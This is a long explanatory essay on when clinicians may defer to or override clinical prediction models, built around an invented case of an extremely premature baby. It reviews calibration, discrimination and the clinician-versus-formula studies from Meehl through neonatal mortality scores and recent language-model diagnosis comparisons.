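# When clinicians may defer to prediction algorithms they cannot check, and when they may override them

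## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Clinical prediction models use facts about a patient to estimate the probability that a disease is present or that some outcome, such as death, will follow. Thousands of new ones appear every year (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*), but few are ever used in patient care. Some of the models in use predict death or deterioration better than the clinicians who use them, though those clinicians usually cannot see how the model arrived at a given figure. When may a clinician, or a parent deciding for a newborn, follow such a model against their own judgement, and when may they override it?

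In an invented case, a baby boy is born after 24 weeks of pregnancy, some sixteen weeks early. Software on the neonatal unit uses his weight, his sex and a few other facts to estimate an 80% chance that he will die despite active treatment, which is care aimed at his survival, as opposed to comfort care. The model is validated, meaning that researchers have tested it on babies whose data they had not used to build it. The screen shows the percentage but no reasons. The consultant, the senior doctor in charge, has just examined him and puts the chance of death at 50%. His parents must soon decide between active treatment and comfort care.

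His age makes the choice a real one. According to *Prediction of Mortality in Very Premature Infants*, a 2011 systematic review, age and weight alone leave the outlook uncertain for babies born between about 23 and 27 weeks in the developed world. *Opportunities and Challenges of Prognostic Models for Extremely Preterm Infants* (de Boer, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) describes how some countries keep a "grey zone" for such births, in which both intensive care and comfort care are permissible and parents share in the decision. In countries without a grey zone, doctors treat every baby actively.

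### What to believe, what to do, and who answers for it

People who argue about this case tend to treat three separate questions as one. The question of belief is how likely this baby is to die if the staff treat him. The question of action is whether they should treat him. The question of accountability is who owes the parents an explanation, and who bears the blame if the decision turns out badly.

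Deciding which estimate to believe may not change which treatment to choose. Suppose the parents would want active treatment if their son had at least a 10% chance of living. The model's estimate is 20% and the consultant's is 50%, so the parents should choose treatment on either estimate. But if they would want treatment only if his chance were at least 25%, they would choose comfort care on the model's estimate and treatment on the consultant's.

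Where the line falls depends on how the parents weigh the outcomes. Treatment is worth it to them when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, where *p* is the chance of survival, *B* is the good of treating a baby who survives, and *H* is the harm of putting a baby through intensive care when he dies anyway. A line at 25% therefore amounts to counting *B* as three times *H*, and a line at 10% to counting it as nine times *H*. This calculation is crude and leaves out, among other things, the disabilities that some survivors live with. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the same arithmetic to surgery on ovarian tumours. Operating extensively on every woman with at least a 10% risk of cancer means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries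 proposed thresholds for that decision from 5% to 40%. No amount of data on tumours would have resolved their differences, because they were weighing harms rather than estimating risks.

The ethicists Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, make a similar separation with an imaginary patient of 75 who has a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An imaginary system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor would rather watch and wait. The disagreement is over whether the clot or a bleed is the greater danger, not over what the scan shows, and one could defend either plan as the cautious choice. Two people can also read the evidence differently and choose the same treatment. The baby's model is simpler than the imaginary system because it returns only a probability, not a recommendation.

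In shared decision-making as practiced in the United States, clinicians supply the medical facts, parents supply their values, and they reach the choice together. *When the facts aren't really facts*, an essay on decisions at the edge of newborn life, accepts much of this but objects that it treats the facts as fixed. A baby's chances depend partly on what the staff do next. The prediction therefore needs the words "despite active treatment", because 80% is his risk if they treat him, and his risk under comfort care is different.

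People remain accountable even when a machine makes the prediction. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, distinguish the algorithm's output from the clinician's final decision, which is what affects the patient. For Pozzi and colleagues, being answerable to a patient involves reconstructing the reasons for a course of treatment. If the consultant adopts the model's 80% estimate, she can tell the parents how well the model has done on other babies, but not what it was about their son that produced the figure. People could agree that 80% is the best available estimate and still dispute whether the model's track record is enough of an explanation.

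### From a points score to a neural network

The most common kind of prediction model is a regression. Researchers use a version called logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. A computer multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds the results into a total *s*, and converts the total into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^−s). A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of about 1.4 gives 80%. The computer chooses the weights that best fit the known outcomes of past patients.

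A points score is rougher and uses whole numbers that a nurse can add up on paper. *What factors predict length of stay in a neonatal unit* discusses one example, the Score for Neonatal Acute Physiology, which measures how ill a newborn is. Its developers later simplified it to make it easier to use, but even with the simpler version, users must assume that any test that wasn't done would have come back normal.

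Neural networks are at the other end. They pass the facts through several layers of weighted sums, and each layer's results become the next layer's inputs. There can be so many weights that no single one corresponds to anything a doctor could name. Researchers have built such networks for newborns too, as in *Prediction of neonatal deaths in NICUs* (neonatal intensive care units).

A clinician may be one who "cannot check" a model for either of two reasons. The first is that the model is opaque, meaning that its user cannot follow how it got from the patient's data to the prediction. A model can be opaque because it is complex or because of how its developers release it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that some models are available only as software or through a server. The second is that the clinician lacks the means to check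 even an open model, for example because she has four minutes and no training in statistics. Grote and Keeling list opacity and shortage of time as separate obstacles to correcting an algorithm's mistakes. A colleague with more time could help with the shortage of time, but not with a network whose workings nobody can follow.

Being able to see inside a model also helps a doctor less than one might expect. She can read the coefficient that a regression gives to birth weight, but she cannot tell whether it is right without the records of a great many babies. So whether a model is open or opaque, she has to rely on its track record, and she needs to know what a good track record consists of.

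### How to read a model's record

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If you pick at random one baby who died and one who lived, the AUC is the chance that the one who died had the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on rank, so Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100, which would turn the baby's 80% into 0.8%, would not change its AUC.

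Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 babies it gives an 80% risk of death will die. The definition has to refer to groups because, as Riley and colleagues say in their guide to validation, nobody can observe an individual's probability, only whether the event happened. Whether the baby lives or dies, the outcome does not prove either the consultant's 50% or the model's prediction wrong.

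Both figures can even be well calibrated. Suppose the model gives each of 100 babies an 80% risk of death, and 80 die. Suppose also that the consultant had picked out 20 of the 100 as unusually vigorous, from signs the software does not record, and that 10 of those 20 died, along with 70 of the other 80. The model's 80% is then accurate for the whole group, even though the rate among the babies she picked out is 50%. This baby belongs to both groups, and the rate in the smaller group is the better guide to his risk, provided she can reliably identify such babies. Only a record of her past predictions could show whether she can, and consultants rarely keep one.

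A single percentage also doesn't show how firmly the data support it. Riley and colleagues give the example of an online calculator for head injuries, which shows a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 48% to 69%. The interval reflects the limited number of patients used to develop the model. Another sample of the same size might have produced a different figure in that range. Most models give no interval. If the baby's 80% came with an interval from 45% to 95%, the consultant's estimate would lie inside it, and the disagreement would look much smaller.

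External validation means testing a finished model, without refitting it, on patients from places or years other than those used to build it. A model's performance on its original patients overstates how well it will do on others, because its weights fit the quirks of that group as well as the general pattern. Randomly splitting one hospital's patients in half, then building the model on one half and testing it on the other, is not external validation, although researchers sometimes call it that. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, think it arguably misleading to call any model "validated", because performance varies between places and periods, and a study that finds poor performance is still a validation study. The parents in the invented case therefore learn little from the word "validated" unless somebody adds where and when the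 model was tested, and with what result.

Often a hospital does not use the probability itself but a cut-off, above which the software flags the patient. Two measures describe a flag. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the rule flags, and specificity is the share without the outcome whom it leaves alone. Neither is what a parent wants to know on hearing that their baby has been flagged. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, and it can be surprisingly low. Take 1,000 babies in intensive care, of whom 80 will die, and a rule with 75% sensitivity and 80% specificity (the numbers are invented):

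| | Die | Live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 184 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 736 | 756 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The rule flags 60 of the 80 babies who die. It also flags 184 of the 920 who live, because even a modest error rate produces many false alarms in a group that large. About 25% of the 244 flagged babies die, so a doctor who took the flag to mean "this baby will probably die" would be wrong about three times in four. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged babies who die, depends heavily on how common death is in the group. Among 1,000 much sicker babies, of whom 500 will die, the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 375 who die and 100 who live, raising the value to 79%.

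None of these measures can show by itself that a hospital ought to use a model. Van Calster and colleagues say that there is no AUC above which a model becomes useful. Poor calibration may not matter if it affects only patients for whom the decision is already clear. For parents whose decision depends on whether the chance of survival is above 25%, confusing a 10% chance with a 15% chance would not change the decision, but confusing 20% with 30% would.

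### Deference, override, and two ways of going wrong

Deference means adopting the model's prediction in place of one's own because of the model's record. The consultant defers if she drops her estimate of 50% and tells the parents 80%. Override means seeing the model's output and deliberately judging or acting against it. The consultant overrides the model if she sees the 80% and still tells the parents 50%. Parents who accept the 80% and still choose active treatment have not overridden the model, because it made no recommendation about treatment. A doctor who never opened the software has not overridden it either.

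Clinicians also have options between deferring and overriding. The consultant might settle on 65%, examine the baby again, or give the parents both figures and explain why they differ. Pozzi and colleagues object that treating deference and override as all-or-nothing policies neglects these options. The doctor in their example ends up considering a short course of blood thinners, which was neither her first plan nor the system's.

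Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. The consultant would show the first if she abandoned a sound bedside finding because of the algorithm's score, and the second if she worried less about a deteriorating baby because no alarm had sounded. Under-reliance means giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) calls it "automation distrust bias" and traces it to a general suspicion of AI or to an inflated regard for common sense and human expertise. Experimenters can measure both faults by deliberately giving people some right and some wrong advice, but a single bad outcome doesn't prove either. A doctor who follows a well-tested model and loses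 a baby it predicted would survive has not necessarily relied on it too much.

Both mistakes hurt patients. If the 80% is the better estimate and the consultant overrides it, parents who would have chosen comfort care may agree to weeks of ventilation and needles for a baby who was likely to die anyway. If the 50% is the better estimate and she defers, a baby with an even chance of survival may get comfort care and die. The second mistake is harder to notice afterwards because the baby's death will seem to confirm the prediction. Harm from wrongful overrides is poorly documented in medicine because hardly anyone has studied it. Pozzi and colleagues had to take their example from a theme park, where a rollercoaster crash seriously injured five people after staff overruled a computerised safety system.

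### What different kinds of evidence can settle

On the question of belief, studies that compare clinicians' forecasts with a model's for the same patients can show which were more accurate on average, but not whether the consultant in this case has noticed something the model lacks. Studies of newborn cohorts are closer to this case, but they record survival under whatever treatment those hospitals chose to give. Mathematical analysis can give the exact conditions under which a person who overrides some predictions will do better than the model alone, but only observation can show whether real clinicians meet them. Whether a record of accuracy is a good enough reason to believe an opaque model is a philosophical question that more data will not settle.

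Studying how people act on a model's predictions requires other kinds of evidence. Controlled experiments can show whether advice changed people's judgements, and in which direction, but judging a test case is different from making a decision about a patient. Records of systems in everyday use show whether a model stays accurate in a new hospital and whether staff heed its alerts. They are weaker evidence of whether patients benefited, because much else in a hospital changes at the same time. Establishing benefit requires a trial that compares patients whose care includes the model with similar patients whose care does not. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review of models for gallbladder surgery, treats this benefit, which it calls clinical impact, separately from every measure of predictive performance.

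Evidence about accountability can show what people expect and what the law requires. Surveys can record whom patients and doctors hold responsible, mock juries can show how lay people assign blame when a doctor followed or rejected a model, and legal texts specify who must be able to intervene. Deciding who ought to answer to the parents also requires a moral argument.

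## Comparison studies: clinicians against statistical models

One baby's outcome is too little evidence to settle the dispute between the consultant and the model. In a comparison study, clinicians and a formula make forecasts about the same patients, and researchers later score both sets of forecasts against the outcomes. With several hundred patients, the scores can show which of the two is usually closer.

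In a fair comparison, the formula must be tested on new patients, and it and the clinicians must forecast the same event. The clinicians must commit to their forecasts before anyone knows the result. Whoever records the symptoms should not know the outcome either, because knowing that a man had a heart attack can influence how they describe his chest pain. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage*, a 2008 plan for a new chest-pain rule, reviews the studies behind earlier rules and reports that only four explicitly reported collecting the predictors without knowledge of the outcome, and only one checked how reliable the clinical findings were.

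What a study tests also depends on the information each side receives. If the clinician and the formula receive the same written file, the study tests which of them combines the facts better. If the clinician also meets the patient, it tests whether what she sees and hears makes up for any weakness in how she combines information. A clinician who does worse than the formula in the first kind of study could therefore still do better in the second.

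### From Meehl's book to Grove's meta-analysis

Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, started the modern debate in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed some twenty studies of forecasts in areas such as academic performance and parole violations. Swofford and Champod (2021), writing for forensic scientists in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, say Meehl found the statistical method consistently superior. Meehl's own summary was more careful. He reported that in all but one of the studies, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

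Clinical psychologists reacted badly to it. In 1986 Meehl reviewed about 90 studies, on subjects from football results to liver disease, and found barely half a dozen that favoured the clinician even weakly. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) presented the case to a general scientific audience in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*. They counted nearly 100 comparative studies in the social sciences, and in virtually all of them the statistical method did as well as the human one or better.

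Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) then pooled 136 studies from medicine, mental health, education, crime and business in the meta-analysis *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*. "Mechanical" meant any procedure that always gives the same answer from the same facts. Such procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. Swofford and Champod quote the finding that the procedures' advantage held regardless of the judges' experience. Clinicians did worse relative to the procedures when the available facts included an interview.

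When a formula and clinicians predict equally well, a health service has good reason to choose the formula, because it is cheap and always available. A tie is much less useful to the consultant in the invented case, because it gives her no reason to drop her own estimate. Many of the 136 studies had nothing to do with physical illness. An average across parole boards, admissions tutors and doctors is weak evidence about any one model that predicts newborn deaths, although it is fairly strong evidence against assuming that an experienced professional must do better than a formula.

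### Why a simple formula can win

Unlike a formula, people often give two identical patients different risk estimates. Dawes, Faust and Meehl pointed out that fatigue, recent experience and even small changes in the order of the information can shift a professional's judgement. These shifts lower accuracy because they have nothing to do with the patient.

The formula's weights also come from a regression on the outcomes of every patient in the data. A doctor in an emergency department, by contrast, may never learn what happened to a patient she sent home. When she does learn outcomes, she is likely to remember the unusual ones. Two doctors can therefore become equally sure of opposite rules. Swofford and Champod report that Grove and Meehl argued that clinical experience is an invaluable source of ideas but cannot settle disputes between practitioners, because each side appeals to its own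 experience.

In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg separated the effect of consistency from that of knowing outcomes. He used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had read the personality-test scores of 861 psychiatric patients and rated each patient as more likely neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses, so it could contain no knowledge that the psychologist lacked. When he compared both with the actual diagnoses, the regressions were generally a little more accurate than the psychologists.

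Some algebra makes this less mysterious. Write a judge's rating as *J* = *M* + *e*, where *M* is the part that follows from a fixed weighting of the test scores and *e* is everything else. If *e* is unrelated both to *M* and to the truth, then

corr(*J*, truth) = corr(*M*, truth) × SD(*M*) / SD(*J*),

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose *e* makes up 36% of the variance in the judge's ratings. The ratio of the two spreads is then √0.64, or 0.8. If the imitation correlates 0.50 with the truth, the judge manages only 0.40. Nothing has improved except that the noise has gone.

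The argument depends heavily on the assumption about *e*, though. A judge may depart from her usual rule because she is having a bad day, but also because she has noticed something. Meehl gave the example of a broken leg, a rare and decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Goldberg's result shows that noise outweighed insight in these judges' departures, but they saw only test scores and so had little chance of noticing anything else. A consultant who has just handled the baby has more information than they did.

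### The chest-pain rule at Cook County

The best-known medical example is a rule for emergency patients who may have a heart problem. Lee Goldman and colleagues published the rule, which predicts major cardiac complications within 72 hours, in 1996, based on more than 15,000 patients. It uses only the electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and three other facts: whether the patient has low blood pressure, crackling sounds above the bases of both lungs, and known unstable heart disease (Hoffman 2003, *Decision Rule Improves Cardiac Triage*). A doctor can use these to place the patient in one of four risk groups.

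Philosophers often retell a story about doctors who disagreed with such a rule. Levy (2012), in *Ecological Engineering*, takes it from the journalist Malcolm Gladwell. As Levy tells it, doctors who had accepted that the rule was generally accurate still overrode it when they thought it obviously wrong, and in most of those cases the doctor was wrong. If this is right, it is the evidence the consultant needs, because it concerns the cases where doctor and rule disagree rather than their average accuracy.

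The hospital in Gladwell's story is Cook County in Chicago, where Brendan Reilly led the research. In *Impact of a clinical decision rule on hospital triage of patients* (2002), Reilly and colleagues compared 207 patients admitted before the hospital adopted an adapted version of Goldman's rule with 1,008 admitted afterwards. After the change, doctors sent 36% of patients without major complications to an observation unit or an unmonitored ward instead of a cardiac bed, up from 21% (the study's measure of "efficiency"). They sent 94% of patients with major complications to a cardiac bed, up from 89% (its measure of "safety"), though chance could easily explain this second increase.

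The safety figures are based on very few patients. Hoffman gives the counts as 8 of 9 before and 33 of 35 after. The uncertainty interval for the change is from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 39, so there is no sign that the rule made care less safe, but the study could have missed a modest drop. The gain in efficiency is much more certain, and it came entirely from different decisions about patients in the very low risk group.

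The abstract of the 2002 study contains no count of overrides that turned out badly. The closest figure is for efficiency, which was 38% among patients whose doctors used the rule and 27% among patients whose doctors didn't. Doctors used the rule for 832 of the 1,008 patients. Not using a rule is different from overriding it, and the two groups of patients may also have differed. The rule also predicts complications, not heart attacks as Levy says. His version may be based on something Gladwell learned at the hospital, but it is a third-hand report and therefore weak evidence.

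Even if the claim is accurate, it proves less than it seems to. The journal-club appraisal in Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form* (2019) sets out how often complications followed in each risk group:

| Risk group | Goldman's patients (1996) | Cook County patients (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 11% |
| Moderate | 8% | 4% |
| Low | 4% | 6% |
| Very low | 0.6% | 0.8% |

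If doctors overrode the rule only by sending some very low risk patients to cardiac beds, about 99 in 100 of those patients would have no complication, even if the doctors chose them at random. "The doctor was usually wrong" would then be true of any doctor who was ever cautious. A useful test would compare complication rates between the very low risk patients whom doctors sent to cardiac beds and those they did not. If the rates were 3% and 0.5%, the doctors would have noticed a real difference in risk, although 97% of their overrides would look needless afterwards.

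In the Cook County figures, the middle two groups were also in the wrong order, with more complications among low-risk patients than moderate-risk ones. This may be chance, since there were so few complications. Still, a doctor there who treated the line between "low" and "moderate" as settled would have been relying on the least-supported part of the rule.

Doctors still depart from chest-pain protocols, and they seem to do so more often when the danger to the patient is less clear. *Adherence to Accelerated Diagnostic Protocol for Chest Pain in Five Emergency Departments*, a Canadian study from late 2025, covers about 14,000 patients. Care followed the protocol for 92% of high-risk patients but only 22% of those at indeterminate risk. Within the indeterminate group, adherence varied with the result of the first blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. It was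 75% when the result was 20 to 99 nanograms per litre, and 7% when it was 4 to 19. These rates don't show whether doctors were right to depart from the protocol.

### Inferring judgement from what doctors do

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) inferred what doctors believed from which emergency patients the doctors tested for heart attack, rather than asking them for forecasts. They trained a machine-learning model on a large hospital's records to predict which patients would have a blockage that needed treatment. To find disagreements between the doctors and the model, they looked for patients who were tested despite a low predicted risk and patients who were not tested despite a high one.

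Mullainathan and Obermeyer found many low-risk patients who were tested and many high-risk patients who were not. Tests on the low-risk patients rarely found anything. The untested high-risk patients are harder to assess, because they have no test results and their doctors may have had good but unrecorded reasons for not testing them. So the researchers followed these patients to see who had a heart attack, died or had another serious cardiac event in the following weeks. Many did, often enough to suggest that they had needed a test.

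As a further check, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences in testing rates between shifts. Patients don't choose who is on duty, so the shift they get is somewhat random. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing had better outcomes, but the extra testing made no such difference for low-risk patients. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of accuracy alone, because it covers cases where doctor and model disagreed and includes patients' outcomes. Doctors' errors appeared to come partly from using too simple a picture of risk and giving too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. The study does not show that any particular untested patient should have been tested, and it can't show what doctors would have done if they had seen the model's prediction.

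### Where clinicians match the score

Clinicians and statistical models perform much more similarly when the outcome is death and the clinicians have seen the patient. Brabrand, Hallas and Knudsen (2014), in *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality*, studied 2,848 emergency admissions to a Danish hospital, 89 of which ended in death. The first nurse or nursing assistant to see each patient and the first doctor to do so each wrote down the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the patient would die in hospital. They had not yet seen the initial test results, but they usually had the patient's vital signs, history and medication list. For comparison, the researchers calculated the Worthing physiological score, which uses five vital signs and the patient's level of consciousness.

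The nursing staff reached an AUC of 0.82, the doctors 0.76 and the score 0.78. The three results are statistically indistinguishable, but this is weak evidence that the doctors and the score perform equally well. The doctors gave forecasts for only 734 admissions, 21 of which ended in death, and their confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.86 is wide enough that either could be better. The staff also had information that the score did not include, because they could see the patient.

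The staff's estimates were poorly calibrated, meaning that their percentages did not match the observed death rates. Of the 172 patients to whom the nursing staff gave a risk of at least 10%, only 15 died, or 8.7%, and of the doctors' 97 such patients, only 5 died. The score's probabilities did match the death rates, but the researchers had produced them by fitting the score's points to the death rates in this same group of patients. They did not adjust the staff's estimates in this way. More experienced nursing staff seemed to predict better, with an AUC of 0.87 for those with fifteen years' experience or more and 0.73 for those with under five. Grove, by contrast, found that experience made no difference.

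Brabrand and colleagues also cite Sinuff and colleagues' 2006 review of 12 intensive care studies, in which doctors were significantly better than scoring systems at identifying patients at risk of dying. In emergency medicine, a review by Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017) reached the conclusion in its title, *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment, and Are Seldom Superior*. The lack of comparisons matters as much as their results, because developers can publish and promote a rule without checking whether the doctors who will use it already do as well.

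Clinicians do not always predict death so well. Cox, Onrust and colleagues (2021), in *The simple observational critical care studies*, asked students, nurses and physicians at a Dutch hospital whether each of 827 newly admitted intensive-care patients would survive. The AUCs were 0.61 for students, 0.62 for nurses and 0.68 for physicians. Physicians expected 17% of the patients to die and students expected 11%, but 22% died. These AUCs are lower than the Danish ones, but Cox and colleagues accepted only "yes" or "no". A yes-or-no answer cannot rank two patients who are both expected to live, so its AUC is just the average of its sensitivity and specificity. This puts anyone who must answer that way at a disadvantage against a score with a hundred possible values.

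At the other extreme, Zelis, Mauritz and colleagues (2019), in *Short-term mortality in older medical emergency patients can be predicted*, tested clinicians' first impressions. Nurses and doctors in two Dutch emergency departments rated 602 patients aged 65 or over before taking a history, examining them or seeing any test result. Their AUCs for death within 30 days were still between 0.71 and 0.75, although the doctors had a median of only two years' experience. Neither Dutch study compares the clinicians with a score, so we can't tell which would have predicted better. The studies do show how much clinicians can learn from a brief look at a patient, and most of that information is never entered into a model.

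Differences in the information available to clinicians and formulas explain the results reasonably well. Formulas did best where the clinician worked from much the same recorded facts and had only to combine them. Clinicians did about as well as the formula when they had seen the patient and the formula was a crude score of half a dozen measurements. A modern model with hundreds of inputs is harder to match than the Worthing score, and the Danish results do not show that nurses would match it.

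### Language models and written cases

The newest comparisons involve large language models and mostly concern diagnosis, not the risk of a future event. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025) pooled 83 studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians*. The AI models gave the right diagnosis 52% of the time, which was not significantly different from physicians overall but was significantly worse than expert physicians. Takita and colleagues judged most of the studies to be at high risk of bias. The studies went up to mid-2024, so most of the models are now several generations old.

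Studies soon reported much larger gaps. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise in which the solver asks questions and orders tests before naming a diagnosis. Their best system solved about 86% of the cases, while a group of experienced physicians averaged 20%. Unlike in ordinary practice, the physicians worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines. They were also generalists, and the journal had published the cases because they were hard. The result is weak evidence of how the system and physicians would compare on ordinary patients, many of whom have a common illness or none.

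*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, first appeared in late 2024 and used records of real patients from a Boston emergency department as well as written test cases. A language model and attending physicians each gave a second opinion from the same text, and other doctors rated the answers without knowing whose they were. The model did at least as well as the physicians. Giving both sides the same information made the comparison fair, but it also took away the physicians' main advantage, which is seeing the patient. Both worked from notes by someone who had already examined the patient and decided what to record. Newer models would presumably score higher on all these tasks, but they would still depend on such notes.

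### Averages, disagreements and decisions

Suppose a model makes the right yes-or-no forecast for 860 of 1,000 patients and doctors do so for 840. If they disagreed on 100 patients, the model was right for 60 of them and the doctors for 40, so a doctor who kept to her own forecast had a fair chance of being right. If they disagreed on only 24, the model was right for 22 and the doctors for 2. The model's overall advantage is 20 patients in both cases. Studies that report only overall accuracy therefore omit what a clinician who disagrees with a model most needs to know, which is how often each is right when they disagree.

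The Danish data go some way towards supplying it. Brabrand and colleagues sorted patients by the Worthing score and then, within each band of the score, by the risk that the nursing staff had given them. The cells show how many died:

| Worthing score | All patients | Staff said 0–4% | Staff said 5–9% | Staff said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 12 of 939 (1.3%) | 6 of 757 (0.8%) | 3 of 96 (3.1%) | 3 of 86 (3.5%) |
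| Intermediate risk | 17 of 447 (3.8%) | 6 of 313 (1.9%) | 2 of 62 (3.2%) | 9 of 72 (12.5%) |
| High risk | 3 of 17 (17.7%) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 14 (21.4%) |

The score does not distinguish among the 447 patients in the middle row, yet death was more than six times as common among those who worried the nursing staff as among those who did not. The staff were seeing something that the score left out. The score also added information to the staff's judgment. Among the patients who worried the staff, shown in the last column, the death rate climbed from 3.5% to 12.5% to 21.4% as the score rose. The exact percentages are unreliable, since one cell has 9 deaths and another has 3, but the pattern is still evidence against always following the score and against always following the nurse. No such pattern appeared for the doctors' estimates, though the doctors made far fewer of them.

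Agreement between clinicians was also informative. The AUC was 0.90 when a nurse and a doctor gave risks within five percentage points of each other, and 0.73 when they differed by more. Cox and colleagues found that counting how many of their three judges expected the patient to die raised the AUC less, to 0.70. A consultant who disagrees with a model might therefore benefit from asking a colleague who has examined the baby and has not yet seen either the model's estimate or the consultant's.

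A doctor can accept a rule's prediction and still have reason not to follow its recommendation. In *Performance and potential impact of a chest pain prediction rule* (1999), Reilly and Durairaj compared doctors' decisions for 207 patients with those that Cook County's rule might have recommended. Cook County had not yet introduced the rule, and the doctors had not used it. Of the patients at very low risk of cardiac complications, 27% had other illnesses that needed inpatient treatment. A doctor who admitted one of them for pneumonia, for example, was not disputing the rule's prediction, which covered only cardiac complications. The availability of beds also matters. Washington University in St. Louis notes that a rule that sends moderate-risk patients to monitored beds is of limited help in a crowded department with none free.

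A change in a rule's accuracy can also help with one decision and hurt another. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, a 2026 study of people who called an out-of-hours service with chest pain, compares two short scores with the protocol the telephone staff already used. The scores had higher specificity, so they would have raised fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity was lower, so they would have missed more of the people in danger. This makes them less suitable than the protocol for a service whose first priority is not to miss a heart attack.

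*Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (2006), a guide to testing prediction tools, separates prediction rules from decision rules. A prediction rule gives a patient's risk, while a decision rule recommends what the doctor should do about it. To turn a prediction rule into a decision rule, somebody has to choose the thresholds and the actions. Clinicians cannot know whether the resulting rule will help or harm patients without a study of what happens to patients when it is used.

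## Cohort studies and surveys: predicting death in newborn babies

The chest-pain and emergency-admission studies were of adults. Far fewer researchers have tested whether a model also beats clinicians at predicting death in newborns, and the best-known study is of babies born about thirty years ago.

### Daily forecasts in a Chicago unit

In 1996 and 1997, William Meadow, John Lantos and colleagues followed babies on ventilators in a Chicago intensive care unit. They published the results in 2002 as *Serial Assessment of Mortality in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*. They took forecasts from the Score for Neonatal Acute Physiology (SNAP), a severity score that gives points for the worst disturbance in each organ system. They calculated it on the first day of life and then at intervals until the baby died or came off the ventilator. On every day of ventilation they also asked nurses, junior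 doctors and senior doctors whether the baby would live to go home. They collected 2,028 scores for 285 babies and more than 11,000 staff predictions for 230.

On the first day, the babies who later died had an average score of 24, against 13 for the survivors. By day ten the averages were 12.7 and 10.0, a difference that could be due to chance. If the scores followed bell curves, the AUC would be about 0.85 on day one and 0.65 on day ten. Sixty percent of the deaths came before day ten, including those of many of the sickest babies, so the remaining babies were more alike and harder to rank.

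Deaths did not outnumber survivals on any day or at any level of the SNAP score, so the score's positive predictive value never rose above one half. These data gave no support to a doctor who told parents that their baby's score, however high, meant he would probably die.

A 45% risk of death is still worth knowing about, so this is less damaging to the score than it sounds. SNAP's successor, SNAPPE-II, uses fewer physiological measurements and adds birth weight, smallness for gestational age and a low Apgar score (a rating of a baby's condition minutes after birth). Richardson, Corcoran and colleagues (2001) tested it on 14,610 babies of all weights and obtained an AUC of 0.91. Yet most babies with fairly high scores lived. SFAR, the French society for anaesthesia and intensive care, lists deaths by score in *Ressources et utilitaires*. Nearly four in five of the 476 babies who scored 50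 to 59 survived. The score was well calibrated for this group, with 102 deaths predicted and 105 observed.

The AUC of 0.91 was high partly because many babies were easy to rank. More than 16,000 scored under 10, and only 48 of them died. *Improving Prediction of Survival for Extremely Premature Infants* (2024) reports that scores of this kind do less well among extremely small babies, so the 0.91 does not show how well SNAPPE-II would perform for babies born at 24 weeks.

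For 61 babies, at least one member of the Chicago staff predicted death on at least one day. Of these babies, 35 (57%) died and 26 survived. The percentage isn't directly comparable with the score's, because one nurse's pessimistic prediction on one day counted against the staff if the baby survived, while a correct prediction counted in their favour even if it was made on the last day of the baby's life.

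The staff's predictions were most accurate for babies who died early. They had consistently predicted death for 82% of those who died before day ten. But for 17 of the 22 babies who died later, many of the staff had expected survival on many days. (The published counts are inconsistent, since 192 survivors and 55 deaths make 247 babies, not 230.) Some of the correct predictions may have been self-fulfilling, because the people who made them could influence whether ventilation continued.

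Staff who wrongly predicted a baby's death had often still recognised a baby in serious trouble. Meadow and colleagues had one-year results for 17 babies who had survived despite a prediction of death. Five had since died, eight had clear neurological abnormalities, one had suspected abnormalities, and three were normal. But a prediction of death is still wrong if the baby lives with a disability, and the parents may see an enormous difference between death and disability.

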